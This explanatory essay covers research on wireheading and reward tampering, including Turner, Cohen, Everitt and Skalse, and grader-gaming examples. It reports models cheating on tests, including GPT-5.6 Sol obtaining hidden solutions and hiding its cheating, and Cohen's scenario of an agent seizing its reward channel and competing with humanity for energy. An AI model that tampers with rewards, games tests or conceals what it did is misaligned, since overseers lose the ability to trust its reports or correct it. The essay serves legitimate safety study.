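In September 2014, Muehlhauser and Hibbard published *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page opinion piece, in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Both names are on the authors' copy, *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, and in MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014).

The two men argued that researchers can find dangers in whole classes of future AI by studying their mathematical structure, much as scientists worked out the physics of spaceflight before anyone had built a spacecraft. They agreed that several kinds of advanced agent would wirehead, and that Dewey had shown agents like AIXI will generally find and modify whatever produces their rewards. For example, an agent rewarded by people would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

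They said Hibbard had shown that an agent can avoid wireheading under three conditions: it has some foreknowledge of an environment that includes chance events, it has a utility function instead of a reward function, and that function depends on its internal model of the world. This is a stronger claim than Hibbard's original article supported, since the article gave two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. In Everitt and Hutter's later counterexample, the utility function reads the altered reward, so an agent can meet all three conditions and still favor delusion.

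In the article, Muehlhauser and Hibbard also endorsed Dewey's value learners as a line of research. They wrote that such agents could learn and satisfy any initially unknown preferences if designers specify what counts as evidence, but they did not say what that evidence should be. They did not discuss the complexity of human values, how to combine different people's values, or Hibbard's two-stage design. They acknowledged that models based on AIXI might never lead to useful machines.

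In the later interview, Muehlhauser raised computer scientist Michael Littman's objection that such work was like engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Hibbard answered that the first car designers already knew that moving bodies get hurt and that fuel burns. He said people can likewise already foresee that a useful AI will know a great deal about individuals and that nobody will be able to check its every action. He added that since 2001 he had thought the largest risks from AI were political. In his 2012 paper, he had made the same point about the design itself, writing that what matters most is whether an AI's utility function is democratic or serves only a few people.

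## Do systems trained on reward actually go after the reward?

Systems trained on reward often exploit badly specified tasks, but there is little evidence so far that they pursue the reward signal itself. Dewey and Hibbard reasoned about agents such as AIXI, which pursue reward by definition. In most reinforcement learning today, a training program uses the reward to adjust a neural network, but the network's own calculations need not refer to reward.

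### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system on reward does not generally make reward its goal. He calls a system a reward optimizer if, when it must choose between getting the reward and finishing the task, it reliably chooses the reward.

His argument depends on what reward does during training. When a system receives reward, credit assignment identifies which of its decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. At that moment the network is processing the trash, the can and the movements of its arm, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. It could then press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press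 the button again, and its training has given it no reason to want this.

Turner also relies on the argument Dewey used to explain why an agent keeps its utility function. Pressing the button would turn a robot that pursues clean rooms into one that pursues button presses, so the robot leaves the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarked that the robot might still take control of the button to stop people from changing its values. It would then be seeking power, but not to get reward.

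Some theorems seem to support the opposite view, because they prove that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, assigns a value to every state and repeatedly passes the value of rewarding states back to the states that lead to them. A person who learned this way would set off for cocaine on the other side of the world if it were rewarding enough. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where a machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Ring and Orseau's argument has a similar weakness, since they assume the agent has explored enough to find the delusion box.

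Another objection is that training selects for systems that collect a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favors systems that seek red objects as much as systems that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people aim to do that.

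These replies show that training doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking, but they don't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. In a 2023 note, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with. He accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead forever, but he doesn't think real training produces anything close to AIXI. He suspects that whether a system seeks reward depends mainly on how much of its computation consists of searching through possible futures when it acts. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, the writer Gwern objected that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward.

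### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had warned that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. The 2022 paper sets out when an agent would act on that incentive.

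Cohen and Hutter explain the main example in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Reward could equal either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper says 0.9, the agent receives 0.9, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera reads.

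In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind this argument:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis about the box.
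4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. It can beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, if winning is possible.

An example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly and gives up one step's reward to run the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then earn 1 per step, ignoring the effort of taking control. With 1,000 steps left and a 1 percent probability that the camera hypothesis is true, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4.0. This is more than the 0.6 it gives up, so the agent runs the test. With only 100 steps left, the expected gain is about 0.4, so the agent doesn't run the test.

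Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" might be a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game, so the program would never test the more complex one. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards has too little to gain from experiments. Cohen considers the second assumption likely to hold by default but not inevitable, and he has designed an agent that violates it.

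Cohen expects the consequences to be extreme if the assumptions hold. People would soon want to switch off an agent that merely covered its camera, so the agent's best plan is to make interference impossible. Because more energy can always lower the risk of damage from asteroids or people a little further, the agent would compete with humanity for all of it. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would tamper openly, since people could still switch it off. Good behavior in today's systems would therefore be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave, just as Dewey's argument implies that tests on a clumsy cleaning robot are little guide to a skillful one.

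When the interviewers raised Turner's essay, Cohen gave the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must observe some measure of its performance, such as the score, and treat this as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation. He also doubted that a system could collect far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to. He said evolution was slow and could select people only for how they did in the world as it was, which for most of history had no sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm can test a policy in hypothetical situations.

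Part of the dispute is about words, as Cohen noticed. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that the same program just wants to win. The real disagreement is over whether advanced systems will treat reward as information about what they should be doing. Cohen's argument applies fairly well to a system that must keep learning its goal from a signal, but less directly to a network that has finished training and receives no more reward.

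### What this means for Dewey and Hibbard

If Turner is right, the 2011 diagnosis applies to AIXI but not to most trained systems, and Dewey's and Hibbard's remedies become harder to use because they specify what the agent itself calculates. A designer who trains a network can calculate the reward from a carefully chosen utility function, even a model-based one, but the network may end up pursuing something else that correlated with high reward in training. Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and ask how training produces good values.

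Cohen's argument, by contrast, supports Dewey's diagnosis and clearly distinguishes it from Yudkowsky's. The magic box measures the goodness of the world perfectly, so the designers have solved the problem of complex values, but the agent still goes wrong because a physical device has to deliver the measurement. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a better specification would have prevented the failure.

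One could try to avoid the camera by telling the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn such an instruction into a program that follows it, though he doesn't call it impossible. Hibbard's design has a similar gap, because he never describes the procedure that matches a written specification to the learned model.

### Rocks, diamonds and fake pictures

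Tom Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues made the early remedies more precise in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021). They define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimizes a reward signal, so their results don't settle whether training produces such agents. They ask when such an agent would have a reason to tamper, and distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives.

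Their method is to draw the situation as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can directly affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. For an ordinary reward maximizer, one such path runs through the reward function that will be in force tomorrow. The remedy is to remove that path by changing what the agent adds up:

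Reward maximizer: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Agent using its current reward function: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at a future step t, and Θₜ is the reward function in force then. Θₖ is the reward function in force at step k, when the agent chooses. Changing the function after step k no longer raises the total, since the agent scores every future state with Θₖ. Everitt and his colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and list Dewey among those who discussed it.

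One example is a small grid world where the designers want the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. By mistake, the initial reward function gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change either number by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
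|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Sets both numbers to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes when planning | Neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles | Diamonds, after the user's correction |

The agent that plans for changes is the "realistic" agent from Everitt's 2016 work, which protects its goal even when that goal is mistaken. The agent that ignores changes resembles the "ignorant" one, but here that is useful because it lets the user correct the mistake. Designers must therefore choose between protection from accidents and openness to correction.

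The guarantees depend on conditions Dewey's short paper did not state. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might adopt a more cooperative function to win other people's trust. The function must score states of the world, not the reward functions the agent may have later. For the agent that plans ahead, the function must also carry no information about the world, or the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

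The second kind of tampering leaves the reward function intact but feeds it false information, as the delusion box does. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. An ordinary reward maximizer fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. To prevent this, Everitt and his colleagues adapt Hibbard's proposal and calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. They note that Hibbard had shown his method to work only in specific cases, and they work out what it needs in general.

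The reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose a model records a 90 percent belief in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward is the first number, 0.9. If retraining reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward falls to 0.1, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that plans ahead may therefore have a motive to keep its model as it is, but one that ignores later changes does not. Ignoring later changes thus helps with Hibbard's later worry that his agent would stop updates to its utility function.

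The agent's beliefs also have to include the real diamonds. In the grid, an attempt to add a fifth fake picture clears the lens, so the agent has to remember where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see next. If nothing could ever clear the lens, keeping track of them would not improve the predictions of a model trained only to predict observations. This requirement is more specific than Hibbard's claim that an agent needs information from its environment, and a designer could check it.

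Everitt and his colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent that combines both remedies has no reason to tamper. They leave open how to write a good reward function and whether the remedies work in practical algorithms.

### Cheating on tests and tampering with rewards

Reports about language models often use "reward hacking" for both exploiting a task and seizing the reward signal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimizing an imperfect stand-in. The paper calls a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Its definition of reward hacking covers optimizing a bad measure of success, whether or not the system tampers with the measuring device.

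Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts lists, and a grader reports how many of ten tests the function passes.

| What the model does | Type of failure | Early argument that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes in the ten expected answers without sorting anything | Exploits an incomplete test | Yudkowsky's |
| Sends the grader false test results | Tampers with the grader's information | Hibbard's, and Dewey's on sensors |
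| Edits the grader so that it always reports ten passes | Tampers with the reward function | Dewey's |

In the first case, the grader works as designed, but its designers left out the requirement that the function sort other lists too. Yudkowsky's argument predicts such omissions when people try to specify everything they value. But sorting has a short, exact definition, so a model that cheats on this test is evidence of a poor test, not of complex human values.

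In a later reply to his critics, Turner writes that almost all observed reward hacking in language models is of the first type. He found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other released model he had used. He says his 2022 claim was only about systems that try to increase the reward signal for its own sake.

The closest thing to a direct test that Turner cites is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. The researchers tried to lead Claude gradually toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken. He takes this as support for his view, and it does count against the idea that any trained system will seize its reward at the first opportunity. But it covers only one series of tests, and Cohen would also expect a system too weak to get away with tampering to leave the reward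 function alone. Turner adds that researchers have no data on reward-seeking that doesn't involve tampering, because a system that works for reward and one that works for the task may behave identically.

Cheating of a broader kind is now common enough to spoil measurements. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

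The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. R&D World gives the three results:

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |

A simple example shows why the numbers are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if METR discards the four attempts, which leaves three successes out of six. So the same behavior can put the model's time horizon below, above or exactly at the length of those tasks. Discarding attempts also removed the data for several of Sol's longest tasks, which helps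 explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited bugs in the test setup, obtained hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. Copying a hidden solution exploits the test without altering the grader, which still compares answers correctly. Exploiting a bug may or may not alter the grader. The attempts to hide the cheating are hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of the task. Still, the test was an evaluation, not training, so there was no reward signal for the model to seize. The cheating may come from habits that training strengthened, as Turner would expect, or from a learned aim of getting high scores.

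OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. But Turner warns that a model's written reasoning can't settle what motivates it. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else. It would contradict his claim only if it valued reward for its own sake.

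A system may be dangerous even if it exploits its task without tampering with the reward signal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from Yudkowsky's premise that human preferences are too complex to write down. They observe that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective. But they argue that once a system is capable enough, pursuing a fixed objective that fails to capture those preferences tends to end in catastrophe. Dewey's and Hibbard's ways of protecting the signal would not help in that case.

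Turner now considers true reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system in early training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He has withdrawn that argument because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. That text includes claims that clever AIs always try to get reward, and the models may imitate this behavior once they regard themselves as clever AIs.

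He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer by itself. He says a published experiment would prove him wrong if it showed a system that chose reward over the finished task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without any instruction or demonstration that taught it to maximize reward. To rule out imitation, he suggests repeating the experiment with a model trained on no text about AI.
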